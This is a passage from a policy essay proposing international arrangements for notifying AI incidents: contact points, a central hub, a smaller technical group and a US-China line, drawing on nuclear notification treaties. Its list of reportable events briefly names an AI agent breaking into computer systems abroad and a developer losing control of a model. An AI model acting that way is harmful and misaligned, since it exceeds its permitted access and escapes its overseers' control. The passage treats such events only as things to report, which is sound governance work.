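The nuclear approach to military secrets transfers less well to AI. The drafters of the Early Notification Convention could leave out nuclear weapons because a warhead and a power station are separate objects. An army and a hospital may use the same AI model, so an exemption for military systems could hide a fault that also threatens civilians. Governments could exempt military operations but still report any fault they find in a model that civilians also use. Armed forces would probably resist even that, because revealing the fault would show an enemy where to attack.

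### Combining the models

The three models serve different purposes, so governments can use more than one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that scores countries on their AI safety arrangements, treats them as complementary. It gives countries credit for belonging to an international network of computer emergency teams, for signing an agreement on AI risks with another country, and for taking part in multinational exercises.

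A universal agreement could begin with little more than contact points and a duty to send a short message about a few kinds of event. These might include an AI agent breaking into computer systems in another country, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. A smaller group could add near misses, joint exercises and technical information about models. The United States and China could keep their own line for incidents that might look like attacks.

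In the Australian case, the US government would have sent the same short message to Australia and to the central hub on 13 August. Members of the smaller group would have received enough detail to search their own systems for similar visits. China would have heard through the hub, and would have been told by direct line only if the agent had also entered Chinese systems.

This arrangement has drawbacks. All channels would need to carry the same text to avoid contradictions like those over Krško. Members of the smaller group might lose interest in the wider one, as some European governments may have done after 1987. A rule that every urgent message to the group also goes to the hub would help prevent this, at least for events that the universal agreement covers.

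The parts can also be set up at different times. Governments can name contact points now, and a small group can test its procedures while a universal agreement is still under negotiation. A reporting duty for developers is more urgent than either step.
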